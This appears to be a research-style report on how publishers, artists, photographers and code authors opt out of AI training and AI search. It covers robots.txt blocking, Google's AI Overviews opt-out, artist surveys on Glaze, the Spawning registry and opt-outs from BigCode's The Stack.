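Many publishers that block AI training crawlers still allow AI search crawlers. In IPTC's count, 38.1% block GPTBot but only 20.0% block OAI-SearchBot, the crawler behind ChatGPT's search results. So at least 47% of the publishers that block OpenAI's training crawler allow its search crawler. Zhu found the same gap, 18 percentage points, between how often high-accuracy outlets blocked a company's training crawler and how often they blocked its search crawler. Among low-accuracy outlets the gap was 4 points. Zhu's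 interpretation is that publishers distinguish between a use that takes their content and one that may send readers back.

The remaining publishers block both training and search crawlers, and some may not have meant to. According to Zhu, the gap between blocking training and blocking search opened after OpenAI named GPTBot in August 2023, which gave publishers an obvious target. It narrowed after July 2024, when Cloudflare introduced a button that blocks AI crawlers as a group. A publisher that wanted to refuse only training but pressed the button because it was quick would appear to refuse search too.

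### Blocks that publishers later removed

A block can also be temporary. Liu and colleagues saw 484 popular sites drop their rules against GPTBot, including sites owned by Condé Nast (*The New Yorker*, *Wired*) and Dotdash Meredith (*People*, *Investopedia*), which both announced licensing deals with OpenAI. *The Atlantic* and Vox Media also lifted their blocks after signing deals. The 484 sites represent far fewer decisions, because one publisher can own dozens of them.

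Some of the contracts also require ChatGPT to link to the publisher's pages when it draws on them, so publishers receive traffic as well as money. Other reversals have no public explanation. In May 2024, more than ten sites owned by Future PLC, including TechRadar and Tom's Guide, removed their GPTBot rules and left the rest of the file unchanged. Three months later, Future's chief executive said the company had no partnership with OpenAI. Liu and colleagues suspect that some smaller publishers have private deals. Future may equally have wanted its product reviews to be used to train ChatGPT.

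When a publisher blocked AI crawlers and later signed a contract, the block had worked as a bargaining position. Zhao and Berman suggest that some publishers accept a short-term loss of traffic to negotiate from a stronger position later. Such a publisher objects to unpaid training but would allow training at the right price. Publishers can't state that condition with the usual robots.txt rules. A newer format, RSL, lets them link to licence terms from the file, but IPTC found only two publishers using it, and both also blocked at least one crawler.

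Reversals make the counts harder to interpret, because a publisher that sold OpenAI a licence and one that never thought about GPTBot can both have no rule against it in robots.txt. In IPTC's data, 56 of the 250 publishers that block at least one crawler do not block GPTBot, and some of them may be paid for that access. A missing rule can therefore reflect an explicit agreement that the file does not show.

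### What a block does to traffic

Publishers might also choose not to block AI crawlers because they expect to lose readers if they do. Zhao and Berman tested this with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in traffic at publishers that had just blocked an AI crawler with the change over the same period at publishers that had not yet done so or never did. The comparison removes any change common to both groups and leaves the part associated with blocking. They ended the analysis in May 2024, when Google launched AI Overviews, which changed traffic for all publishers.

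Weekly visits fell by about 7% in the six weeks after publishers blocked AI crawlers. Three separate measures of traffic gave similar figures, but only one had a 95% interval that excluded zero (about 1% to 13%). One measure tracks browsing by a panel of American households, so the drop was probably not just in crawler visits. Zhao and Berman also checked whether publishers had made other changes at the same time. Of the 24 that blocked, 19 had changed only their AI rules in robots.txt, and the other five had made small changes unrelated to search engines.

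The result is still uncertain. After about 20 weeks, the estimate is negative but not statistically distinguishable from zero. For publishers ranked 101st to 500th by traffic, it is slightly positive but also not distinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the study, which used data up to June 2025, found a 23% loss, according to PPC Land, so the size of the effect has depended heavily on the analysis.

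The proposed explanation is that chatbots mentioned blocked publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them directly. Blocking a training crawler is unlikely to have this effect so quickly, because a model already in use keeps what it has learned, but blocking a crawler that fetches pages for live answers could. By January 2024, a quarter of the reputable news sites in the archived files were blocking ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's crawler for live answers. Zhao and Berman treat a publisher as blocking from the first time it blocks any AI crawler.

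Lin (2026) found that news sites lost traffic rank when they blocked OpenAI's search crawler but not when they blocked its training crawler, according to *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Meng Liu, 2026). (Meng Liu did not work on the study of 484 sites.) If Lin is right, publishers that refuse training lose few readers, at least for now, while publishers that refuse search do lose readers. But a publisher may not know which of its rules drives readers away, and may block none of the crawlers to be safe.

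### The chance to leave Google's AI Overviews

Meng Liu's own study concerns a refusal with a clearer commercial cost. Google's AI Overview is a generated answer shown above the search results, with links to its sources. By mid-2026 it appeared on about 40% of American searches, and two randomised experiments found that it cuts clicks to websites by about 40% when it appears.

For two years publishers could not keep their pages out of Google's AI Overviews without damaging their place in ordinary search. They could block Google's search crawler and disappear from the results, or forbid Google to show any text under their links, which makes people less likely to click. Blocking Google-Extended made no difference, since it doesn't apply to Search. DMG Media, which publishes the *Daily Mail*, told the UK's competition authority that giving up Google's search crawling was "not commercially viable".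 Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone*, and the education company Chegg sued Google.

The UK authority ordered a change in June 2026. On 31 August Google gave websites worldwide a setting that removes a site, or one section of it, from AI Overviews and Google's other AI search features. Google says that using it does not affect ordinary rankings. News/Media Alliance, the American publishers' trade body, had welcomed the plan for this option. Many sites that stayed in AI Overviews only to keep their search traffic should now have left.

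Meng Liu looked for publishers who know about the options among 202,335 websites, grouped by their robots.txt files from before the change. Of these, 14,638 blocked Google-Extended and another 7,251 blocked a different AI crawler, so about 22,000 sites had a record of refusing AI. The other 180,446 blocked none. About half of the blocking sites were publishers or news sites. The data also include 387,171 archived pages of American search results. Each of the 129,057 search terms has two pages from before 31 August and one from after.

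Only the owner can see whether the setting is on, so Meng Liu inferred a withdrawal when a site kept its place in the ordinary results but Google stopped citing it in the overview. This method could be checked against the site of Zyppy, a firm that advises on search rankings, because its owner has confirmed opting out from 1 to 29 September. Before then, Google cited the site in 6 of 10 overviews for searches where it ranked in the top ten, compared with none of 7 while the setting was on.

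Hardly any other publishers followed. A second data source lists each site's 50 most recent citations up to 7 September. Among the 14,871 blocking sites with a full list, more than 99.5% had a citation dated 6 September or later, and the share was also above 99.5% among sites that block nothing. Withdrawals had not appeared by mid-November either. Among Google-Extended blockers that ranked on a single results page, 62 to 64% went uncited before the change and 62% after it. Sites that ranked on 20 or more pages almost never went uncited in either period.

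These comparisons could still hide a small exodus, since Google's choice of sources changes all the time. Meng Liu therefore estimated the following equation, in which "cited" is 1 if Google cites a site in an overview and 0 if it doesn't:

```
cited = page + (site × search term) + rank
      + b1 × (blocks Google-Extended × after 31 August)
      + b2 × (blocks another AI crawler × after 31 August)
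      + error
```

The page term compares sites that appear in the same set of results, which removes the effect of any change Google made to that overview. The site-by-term part compares each site with its own past on the same search, which accounts for sites that Google always cites less often. Rank accounts for a site moving up or down the ordinary results. b1 then measures the extra change among Google-Extended blockers after they gained the right to leave. It would be negative if they had left at a higher rate than the other sites.

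The answer depends on how much weight the largest sites get. Ten sites supply 26% of the observations, so Meng Liu ran the estimate once with every observation counting equally and once with no domain counting for more than 50 observations. The first columns of the table give the raw citation rates before and after 31 August.

| | Google-Extended blockers | Sites that block none | Difference in the changes, in points | Estimate of b1, in points (standard error) |
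|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped | 45.0% → 44.4% | 50.3% → 48.1% | +1.6 | +1.10 (0.33) |
| Uncapped | 46.0% → 42.3% | 54.4% → 52.9% | −2.2 | −2.60 (0.91) |

The capped estimate, which describes the typical site, shows no sign of withdrawal. It isn't good evidence of a gain for blockers either, because their citation rate was already drifting upwards before the change. Allowing for that trend reduces the estimate to 0.30 points, with a 95% interval from −0.86 to 1.46. Google cited these sites about 43% of the time, so if 2% of them had left, their rate would have fallen by roughly 0.86 points. The data can't rule out a loss of that size, but a larger one is unlikely.

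Three blockers, Amazon, PubMed Central and Reddit, produce nearly all of the negative result in the uncapped estimate, which looks like a withdrawal. Without the ten largest sites, the estimate is +0.56 points (standard error 0.46). Reddit's citation rate fell from 51% to 43% in the first week of September and was back at 52% in November. Amazon's fell from 60% to 25% and recovered only to 37%, but the rates for eBay and Home Depot, which don't block Google-Extended, fell as far in September. Google probably changed which kinds of site it drew on. Meng Liu can't rule out that one of the three blockers excluded a section of its site, but none withdrew its whole site.

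Of 423 large blocking sites that ranked often enough to track individually, only Reuters lost all its citations in Google's overviews. Google cited it on half of its results pages in September and on none of 108 in November, although its ordinary listings were unchanged. A Reuters manager had said in June that the company would probably test the setting, but it hasn't said whether it did. Penske Media, which went to court over the overviews, stayed in them. Google cited its sites on 38% of their results pages before the change and 43% in October and November.

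After only eleven weeks, some publishers may still be deciding, though publishers acted faster on earlier controls. Meng Liu checked 93 frequently cited sites that now block GPTBot and found that between 38% and 47% had added the rule within 30 days of it becoming available. Adoption of Google-Extended was slower, at 20% to 28%. The archived results also have a gap between mid-September and early November, so they could have missed a trial like Zyppy's. It might also be hard to detect a publisher that removed only one section, such as recipes.

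The setting also has nothing to do with training. A publisher can refuse training and still accept citations, so blocking an AI crawler is an imperfect sign that it wants to leave the overviews. Nearly two thirds of the sites that block Google-Extended got the rule from Cloudflare's managed file, so many owners may have given the matter little thought. The best test uses the 3,014 publishers and news sites that wrote the rule themselves. The estimate for them is 0.24 points (standard error 0.66), so they seem to have stayed in the overviews too.

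### What staying in reveals

A site owner who opts out of AI Overviews doesn't get back the readers the overviews took. Google still answers the question from other sources, and the site keeps only its ordinary listing further down the page. It also loses the few clicks its citations brought. Researchers who ran one of the experiments on AI Overviews wrote in ProMarket that links inside them attracted about 8% of all clicks. They added that nobody yet knows whether opting out will affect a site's ordinary ranking in the long run, whatever Google says now.

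Publishers that have already lost a lot of search traffic may not want to test Google's AI opt-out. People Inc., one of the largest American magazine publishers, lost 800 million visits from Google between early 2024 and early 2026, according to Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*. Digiday expected subscription-based and niche titles to be more willing to test it, since they depend less on search.

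Publishers also face a coordination problem. Suppose ten newspapers are the only sources on a subject, and a search for it used to send ten readers to each. Google's AI overview cuts that to six. A newspaper that leaves on its own drops to five, because Google can still write the overview from the other nine. If all ten left, Google would have nothing to summarise and each would get its ten readers back. All ten would prefer that, but each does better by staying until it is confident that the others will leave. Coordination is harder in practice because most subjects have far more than ten sources. Some publishers also have another reason to stay. Meng Liu cites trade press reports from September 2026 of a Google scheme, open by invitation to roughly a hundred publishers, that pays them for material used in its AI answers.

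So staying shows that a publisher would rather be cited than watch a rival take its place. It is poor evidence that the publisher accepts the overview, because the publisher might prefer outcomes that weren't offered, such as payment or no overview at all. Meng Liu similarly argues that the search penalty wasn't what kept most sites in, since they stayed after it was removed, but that it may still have harmed them by preventing them from credibly threatening to leave. Now that the threat is credible, publishers that are hard to replace could negotiate payment without ever using the setting.

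The same reasoning applies more weakly to training. Lin's result suggests that a publisher can block GPTBot without losing readers, so not blocking it is better evidence of willingness than staying in the overviews. The evidence would be stronger if publishers were sure that refusing training had no effect on whether ChatGPT recommends them.

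## Do artists know about the tools, and do they use them?

Unlike large newspapers, illustrators often work alone and keep their portfolios with a hosting company that writes the site's robots.txt file. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists and checked the robots.txt files of 1,182 artists' websites. Almost all the artists surveyed wanted a way to block AI crawlers, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Among artists whose host offered a simple switch for refusing AI crawlers, only 17% had turned it on.

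### Who answered, and what they knew

Liu and colleagues recruited artists through social circles and professional networks, including private Discord channels and social media groups, and asked participants to share the survey. They paid $15 an hour, or about $3 at the median time of 12 minutes. After discarding careless and incomplete responses, they had 203 artists who post their work online. Two thirds considered themselves professionals, and 87% made money from their art. Illustration was the most common kind of work, and 89 lived in the United States.

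The participants rated how well they understood several terms, from 1 for no understanding to 5 for full understanding. The researchers included a made-up term, "nearest diffusion tree", to catch people who ticked answers at random. "Website" averaged 4.60, while "robots.txt", the main tool for refusing AI training, averaged 1.99, only slightly above the 1.56 for the made-up term.

The 119 artists who had never heard of robots.txt read a short description of it. Afterwards, 113 of them could roughly explain what the file does, and 75% said they were likely or very likely to adopt it. The description may have raised that figure, because it began by saying that over 90% of artists don't realise they can use the tool, and it called the file a "quick win". It also warned that some companies may ignore the file. Artists who were undecided or unwilling to adopt it mostly doubted that it would work,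 expected it to be difficult, or wanted more information. Of all 119 artists, 77% doubted that AI companies would respect the file.

The 75% figure describes about 89 people who had learned of robots.txt a few minutes earlier, but *Creators Need AI Opt-Out Tools They Can Actually Use* (Hingle, 2026) applies it to professional artists in general. Liu and colleagues report that 47% of all 203 artists were interested in robots.txt or already using it.

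Artists were much keener on the idea of a button, supplied by their website host, that would block AI companies from scraping their site. More than 97% of those asked wanted it, and 185 said they were very likely to turn it on. Many wanted to protect their work, and others objected that they had never agreed to the crawling or that companies were profiting without paying them. Five thought that having refused could help them in a legal case.

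### Glaze, fewer posts and smaller pictures

Many of these artists had already acted without using an opt-out. Of the 203, 169 (83%) said they had done something because of the spread of AI art. About 120 of those 169 (71%, or 59% of the whole sample) used Glaze, a program that alters a picture in ways that people barely notice but that mislead a model about the artist's style. Some used Nightshade, a related program whose alterations are meant to corrupt what a model learns from the picture. Others added watermarks or moved from Instagram to Cara, an art platform they thought offered better protection.

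Many artists also showed less of their work. In an earlier version of Liu and colleagues' study, 144 of 182 participants had taken some action. Of those 144, 60% were posting less and 51% were posting lower-resolution copies, or about 47% and 40% of all participants.

*How Can Visual Artists Protect Their Work from AI Crawlers?*, UC San Diego's summary of the research, describes all the artists who acted as trying to keep their art out of training data. But one possible answer to the question was learning about AI art tools and perhaps using them, so the 83% who acted may include a few artists who responded to AI by starting to use it.

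Even so, the Glaze figure is hard to explain if artists are indifferent. An artist has to run the program on each picture before posting it, which is more work than pressing a button once. Glaze also suits people who post on social media, because the protection is part of the picture and stays with it when it is copied. But Glaze sends no signal that a crawler can read, so a survey of robots.txt files would count an artist who relies on it as not having refused.

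A few artists go further. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) quotes an illustrator who gave up Adobe's software entirely for fear that clients' work would become training data. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 queer artists in the United States, one of whom has stopped posting art online and shares it only in person. This keeps the work away from crawlers, but also from nearly all potential viewers and buyers.

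### From 203 artists to 11 refusals

Far fewer artists had used robots.txt than had used Glaze. The table shows how many of the survey's participants reached each step from knowing about the file to using it. This assumes that none of the artists who said they had no control over their file had used it.

| Group | Artists |
|---|---|
| Took part in the survey | 203 |
| Had heard of robots.txt | 84 |
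| Had heard of it and had a personal website | 38 |
| Of those, did not report lacking control of the file | 29 |
| Had used robots.txt on their site | 11 |

The largest group, 119 artists, did not know that robots.txt existed. Another 46 knew about it but had no website of their own to put it on. Among the remaining 38 artists, 27 did not use it. Nine of these said they had no control over the file, and the other 18 could apparently edit it but had not. When Liu and colleagues asked the 27 why, the most common answer was that they did not know how. The other options included not minding AI training and worrying that the site would be harder to find. Five other artists pointed out that they could edit the file on their own site but not on the other platforms where they posted.

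The 11 users make up 5% of the whole sample, but 38% of the 29 who knew about the file and could apparently edit it. Because that group is so small, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 56%. Even the low end is far above Lawenda's 1.3% for all websites, which suggests that artists who know about the file and can edit it refuse quite often.

### What hosting companies let artists change

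Liu and colleagues also looked at what artists had done on real websites. They collected 1,182 personal sites from the member directories of two American organisations, the Concept Art Association and the Animation Union. They used domain records to identify the company hosting each site, then opened accounts with the most common hosts to see what a customer could change.

| Host | Share of sites | What customers could change in robots.txt | Sites refusing an AI crawler |
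|---|---|---|---|
| Squarespace | 20.7% | Switches for AI crawlers and for search engines | 17% |
| ArtStation | 20.4% | Nothing | 0% |
| Wix (paid) | 9.3% | The whole file | 0% |
| Adobe Portfolio | 4.8% | Switch for search engines only | 0% |
| Wix (free) | 3.5% | Nothing | 0% |
| Weebly | 3.1% | Switch for search engines only | 0% |
| Shopify | 1.7% | Nothing | 0% |
| Carbonmade | 1.5% | Nothing | 100% |

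The figures are not entirely consistent. The shares add up to 65%, but the researchers write that these hosts account for more than 78% of the sites. They also count 293 Squarespace sites, although Squarespace's 20.7% share of 1,182 sites is only 245. The main result holds with either count, since the 49 Squarespace sites that refused AI crawlers are 17% of 293 and 20% of 245.

Only Squarespace and the paid version of Wix gave artists a way to refuse AI crawlers. On Wix, artists had to edit the robots.txt file directly, and none of the 110 paid Wix sites had done so. The researchers tried it and found the interface confusing. If Wix customers had refused at the same rate as Squarespace customers, about 18 of the 110 would have, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The two companies may attract different kinds of artist, but Squarespace's simpler design probably helped.

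Carbonmade, by contrast, refused GPTBot and CCBot for all its customers without giving them a choice. Its 100% rate therefore reflects the company's decision and is no evidence of what the artists wanted.

The zeros in the table can also be misleading. ArtStation and Carbonmade put a test similar to a CAPTCHA in front of all automated visitors, and Weebly blocked ClaudeBot and ByteDance's crawler at the network level. ArtStation and Adobe also promise in their terms not to train generative AI on customers' work or license it for that purpose. An artist who trusts ArtStation's terms and knows about its test may see little need for a robots.txt rule. Wix's terms, by contrast, let it train its own AI tools on customers' content, but only to maintain and improve its services.

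### Why so few artists used the switch

Liu and colleagues compare the 17% on Squarespace with the 75% of newcomers who said they would adopt robots.txt. The artists asked about a one-click button are a closer match, because Squarespace provides almost exactly that. More than 97% of them wanted it, so the gap between what artists say and what they do is about 80 percentage points. The button in the question would block crawlers, whereas Squarespace's switch only edits a file that crawlers may ignore. But Squarespace told customers that their site "won't be scanned to train AI models", so few of them would have noticed the difference.

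The researchers suggest that many artists don't know the tools exist, and that the tools are badly explained. Squarespace's description of its opt-out switch mentioned neither robots.txt nor the names of the crawlers. Turning on the switch added ten names to the site's robots.txt file, including GPTBot, CCBot and Google-Extended. The list had two names linked to Anthropic but not ClaudeBot, so artists who used the switch had not refused Anthropic's main crawler. The list also included ChatGPT-User, so an illustrator could not use the switch to refuse training and still let ChatGPT show a portfolio to a possible client.

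The gap also shrinks if we use the survey's figures for what artists had done instead of what they said they would do. Of the artists surveyed, 41% had heard of robots.txt. Among those who had heard of it and had a website, 29% had used it, or 38% if we leave out the nine who had no control over the file. Multiplying these figures gives an expected rate of 12% to 16% among artists with websites. On Squarespace and paid Wix, the two hosts that allowed a refusal, 49 of about 403 sites had refused, which is 12%. The match could be partly luck, because artists with websites may know more about robots.txt than other artists do, but it makes a serious error about behaviour in either half of the study less likely. The 97% figure for what artists said they would do was a poor forecast of how many would use a button they had to find for themselves.

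Hingle blames low uptake on deliberate choices by the platforms. The hosting table partly supports this, since six of the eight plans gave artists no way to refuse AI crawlers. But most Squarespace customers could refuse them and didn't, so adding the option elsewhere may achieve little unless hosts also tell their customers about it.

A rate of 17% is high compared with other websites. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues tested the most popular sites that use Cloudflare. Of the 1,875 sites whose setting they could determine, only 5.7% had turned on Cloudflare's button for blocking AI crawlers. These sites had more money and technical help than most illustrators, though some may have been blocking crawlers by other means.

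### How typical these artists are

The survey probably overstates how strongly artists in general object to AI. People who hear about a survey on AI crawlers through artists' Discord channels have probably followed the debate about AI art. Two of the researchers, Shawn Shan and Ben Zhao at the University of Chicago, helped develop Glaze, and Karla Ortiz, an artist who has written about plagiarism by AI image generators, helped with the survey. These connections could help explain why 59% of the sample used Glaze, though they give no reason to think that anyone distorted the answers. Jiang and colleagues note that researchers still know little about how artists use Glaze and Nightshade, so there is no good outside figure to compare with the 59%.

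The same bias should make the share of artists who have not heard of robots.txt look too low. Artists who follow the dispute closely enough to use Glaze have had more chances than most to learn about the file, yet 59% of the sample had not heard of it. The share is probably higher among artists who take little interest in AI. Europe may be an exception, since Liu and colleagues think the EU's AI Act may have made artists there more familiar with robots.txt, but only 52 of their participants lived there.

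The website lists are skewed differently, because both directories belong to American organisations in concept art and animation, where many artists work for film and games studios. Someone with a studio job may keep a portfolio mainly to find the next job and not look at its settings for years. The researchers also did not ask the Squarespace customers what they wanted, so the data on wishes and the data on actions come from different people.

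The survey by Jiang and colleagues also found hostility but has a similar weakness. Between October 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed 378 professional visual artists, most of whom had to show evidence of their work, such as a portfolio. About 99% disliked generative AI. The first author, who is also an illustrator, recruited most participants through other artists on social media, and the researchers warn that a survey about AI in the workplace attracts people with strong negative views. The questions were about work and careers, so the survey doesn't show how many of these artists knew about opt-outs.

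How people are recruited can greatly change such results. In that survey, 85% of respondents never used generative AI in their work. Digital Camera World's *Study shows 83% of photographers use AI* reports that 83% of 401 photographers surveyed by VSCO, a photo app company, used AI. Some of the difference is because VSCO's figure includes AI tools that don't generate pictures, but an app company and a network of illustrators probably also reached different people.

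### Writers' notes and photographers' archives

There is less evidence about other types of creators, but it includes other refusals that a count of robots.txt files would miss. One artist interviewed by Taylor and colleagues had seen fan fiction writers ask people, at the top of their stories, not to use them for AI training. The artist doubted that this would stop anybody. These requests are ordinary sentences in the stories, usually on sites the writers don't run, so even Lawenda's search of text files and terms pages would have missed them.

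Photographers appear to be withdrawing pictures. The Association of Photographers, a British professional body, surveyed its members in January 2026, and about 600 of its 3,000 members replied. Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years* reports that they shared 46% fewer images online than a year earlier. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* reports that the average fell from 14,000 images per member to 9,000, a fall of 36%.

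The survey doesn't establish that fear of scraping is the cause, though the association presumes it is. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that the number of commissioned images the association's members licensed fell by 65%, so they had less new work to show. But fewer commissions would slow the growth of a photographer's online archive, not shrink it. Either members took pictures down, or the people who answered in 2026 had smaller archives than the previous year's respondents.

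Photographers seem to use robots.txt much as the artists on Squarespace do. Zyte checked 100 photography sites in 2026 and found that 13% had a rule against ClaudeBot, 11% against CCBot and 9% against GPTBot. The sample is small and may include businesses as well as individual photographers. The percentages also don't count photographers who took their pictures offline but didn't change robots.txt.

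## How many people sign up to do-not-train registries?

Few individuals have used do-not-train registries. The registries should suit illustrators who post only on platforms, because they can list a picture without controlling the site that hosts it. By March 2023, individuals had listed about 40,000 pictures with Spawning, which runs the best-known registry for images. By November 2023, only 91 GitHub accounts had opted out of The Stack, a large dataset of code. Headlines report far higher totals, such as 80 million artworks for Spawning, because one company can opt out millions of works at once.

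### Have I Been Trained

Spawning's search engine, Have I Been Trained, searches LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to pictures on the web. Stability AI used part of the dataset to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion. In December 2022 Spawning announced that Stability AI would respect opt-outs made through the site when it trained Stable Diffusion 3. Artists had until 3 March 2023 to opt out.

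To opt out through Spawning, an artist uploaded a picture, searched the results for copies, marked each match as opted out, then repeated this for the next picture. Spawning reviewed each claim by hand and had no tool ready for removing an artist's images in bulk, according to The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*. AI as Normal Technology's *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It’s not enough* gives a minute per picture as a conservative estimate. At that rate, an illustrator with 300 pictures would need five hours. At $15 an hour, opting out 100 million pictures would take $25 million worth of artists' time, about a quarter of all the money Stability AI had raised.

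After the deadline Spawning announced 80 million opt-outs, up from the 78 million reported in HOLO's *78 Million Artworks Removed from AI Training, Artist-Activist Group Says*. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that individuals submitted more than 40,000 of them through the search tool, while more than 79 million came through platforms such as ArtStation and large rightholders such as Shutterstock. Stable Diffusion's training data contained about 2.3 billion images, so all the opt-outs together made up about 3.5% of it, and those submitted through the tool about 0.002%.

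Accounts differ on whether the 40,000 were artists or artworks. AI as Normal Technology says they "came from individual artists", which is easy to read as a count of people, and The Decoder calls them requests. Open Future, summarising Spawning's announcement, calls them individual artworks. That fits the total, since the 40,000 and the 79 million are added together to give about 80 million artworks, and it fits the procedure, in which artists marked images one by one. The number of artists is unknown, but it must be smaller than 40,000 unless each opted out only one image. If they averaged ten images each, there were about 4,000 artists.

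Even the number of distinct pictures may be below 40,000. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains that the company records each refusal against an image file's address. A website's robots.txt would not protect a picture that a crawler found through a link on another site, and rereading that file for a billion links before every training run would be impractical. A picture with copies at four addresses therefore needs four refusals and may be counted four times.

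The 79 million total is even weaker evidence of what artists wanted. The Decoder reports that the partner platforms either let their artists opt out or excluded the images by default, and the announced total doesn't separate the two.

Some artists who object to AI training also objected to the registry. According to The Decoder, they argued that they should not have to register on a website and hand over more data to leave a dataset they had never joined. Others did not know that anyone had collected their work. *How Do Data Owners Say No* (2025), a study of consent in image datasets, criticises Spawning's approach for this reason and recommends an opt-in system. Registering also had limited benefit because, as AI as Normal Technology noted, OpenAI, Google and Midjourney offered artists no such choice at the time.

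Spawning has since moved into supplying data, and its *Announcing Source.Plus* presents a service for assembling training data that doesn't infringe copyright. The registry still exists, but *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, a profile in a catalogue of data-licensing projects, describes it as in transition, with its public site under maintenance and its latest update in September 2025. The profile doesn't include the number of registered works. With the site down, outsiders can't easily find out how large the registry is in 2026, and the figure of 80 million from three years ago is a poor guide to its current size.

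### The Stack and its lookup tool

Opting out has been easier for software developers than for artists. In October 2022, BigCode, a collaboration led by the AI company Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, released The Stack, a dataset of public code from GitHub. It trained its own code-writing models on the dataset. To build it, BigCode downloaded 137 million repositories (project folders) and kept the files under permissive licences, which let anyone reuse code with few conditions (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, *The Stack*, 2022). Many developers had picked those licences before code-writing models existed, so BigCode also let repository owners opt out.

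At first, an owner had to fill in a form, wait for an invitation to a private repository, and post a request there, which BigCode's staff checked by hand. In November 2022 BigCode added a lookup tool, Am I in The Stack, which shows developers which of their repositories are in the dataset. A few months later it also simplified the request. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes a link that lets anyone logged in to GitHub file the request there in two clicks.

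BigCode reported the number of refusals each time it trained a model.

| Model | Cut-off for requests | Who had opted out | What they asked to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 31 October 2022 | 9 people | 299 repositories |
| StarCoder | February 2023 | 44 people | Not reported |
| StarCoder2 | 20 November 2023 | 91 users and organisations | 1,561 repositories (22,066 files) |

The nine requests came in during the four days between BigCode's release of The Stack, on 27 October 2022, and the cut-off. The lookup tool did not exist until more than two weeks after the release. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that 161 of the 299 repositories were not in the dataset anyway because they had no permissive licence. BigCode removed the other 138.

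Developers had more warning before StarCoder2, because BigCode announced the training run on X and updated the lookup tool so that they could check the new version of the dataset. *The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts the code collection at 654 million files, so the 22,066 files BigCode removed for opt-outs were about one in 30,000. Its malware scan removed 59,442 files, nearly three times as many. Accounts that opted out had an average of 17 repositories with 14 files each, which suggests that most refusals came from people with small projects.

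Opting out took only two clicks, so effort alone can't explain a number like 91. Some developers don't mind their code being used for training. Between January and March 2023, BigCode held interviews and workshops with 50 people, mostly researchers, engineers and community managers in North America and Europe. Most felt neutral or positive about training on their permissively licensed code, and nobody interviewed wanted to opt out. But the participants were willing to spend time with BigCode, several came from organisations that already worked with it, and all had just heard about the tool. Of the developers who did opt out, some told BigCode that they wanted an opt-in or thought it unfair to use their code without paying. Others feared legal liability if a model's output were traced back to them, had left personal information in their files, or thought their code was too bad to learn from.

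Opt-out requests became much more common after StarCoder2. A participant in *Opt-out form*, a discussion on Hugging Face's site, counted more than 1,700 public requests on GitHub. An independent tally, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bigcode-project issue stats*, lists 1,664. Both figures are counts of requests, not people, and some developers probably filed more than one, since Ecosyste.ms lists one outside account with eight posts across BigCode's repositories and several with four.

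Part of the increase may be due to a change in the dataset. Version 1 kept only permissively licensed code, but version 2 added files with no licence, whose authors never gave permission for reuse. Kocetkov and colleagues found no licence in 82% of the repositories they downloaded, so many developers whose code was left out of version 1 would have found their code in version 2. Publicity after the release may also have added to the increase, since most people learn about a dataset only once it is in use.

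### Requests that developers say went unanswered

BigCode planned to update the dataset every three months and required everyone who downloaded it to switch to the latest version. Developers complain that BigCode didn't follow this plan. The participant who counted 1,700 requests thought that BigCode had not acted even on the earliest ones. In another thread, *Legal issue(s)*, arborelia complained that Hugging Face had ignored most opt-out requests, a year's worth.

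In arborelia's case, the lookup tool showed that BigCode had removed the code from version 2.1 of the dataset, but Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1, which contained it, and StarCoder2 had trained on the older version. BigCode had therefore acted on at least some of the later requests, so an open request on GitHub doesn't prove that the code is still in the newest release. Old copies are the harder problem, because developers can keep training on them. *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, used a subset of The Stack that reflects only requests made up to 9 February 2023, so it doesn't account for refusals made that summer, even though the model was released three years later.

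Copies of the code also remain in other people's repositories, because the licences allow anyone to copy it. *StarCoder* (2023) acknowledges that the opt-out covers only the owner's own repository. BigCode let owners decide because GitHub gives them control over the repository and because BigCode could then check requests automatically. This leaves out contributors, who may have written much of a project without owning it.

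Hugging Face's code team released The Stack v3 in July 2026. The team crawled GitHub directly, up to 7 August 2025, and the training set holds code from 173 million repositories. Hugging Face says it applies opt-outs before each release and removes further repositories before each update. Like version 2, version 3 includes files without a licence. Version 2 listed the identifiers of files, which users then fetched from a separate archive, whereas version 3 contains the files themselves. A company that has downloaded version 3 keeps the code from any repository removed in a later update unless it replaces its copy.

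Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* reports that the larger of the two v3 collections covers 224 million repositories. Hugging Face hasn't said how many it removed on request. Even if each of the 1,700 requests covered 17 repositories, the average in 2023, the total would be about 29,000, or one in 7,700.

The release prompted an argument among the developers of NixOS, an operating system maintained by volunteers. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor asked someone with the authority to opt out the whole organisation to do so, since contributors could not. Others replied that the project's licence already permits any use, and that people with strong views should choose a stricter licence before they publish. One wanted models to train on the code so that they would get better at writing for NixOS. Another saw little point in opting out, assuming that every commercial coding model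 had already trained on it. A member put the question on the steering committee's agenda. Whatever the committee decides, a count of requests will show one refusal or none, and will not reflect the disagreement among contributors.

### Common Crawl's list of legal requests

Common Crawl's list consists of publishers that sent it legal opt-out requests. On 17 September 2025 it began publishing every request it had received, because many users of its archive didn't know about them, but it gave no total (Common Crawl, 2025). *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the list includes the BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, the *Washington Post*, News Corp, the Associated Press, Reuters and *Le Monde*. One entry, from the American trade body News/Media Alliance, covers more than 900 news websites.

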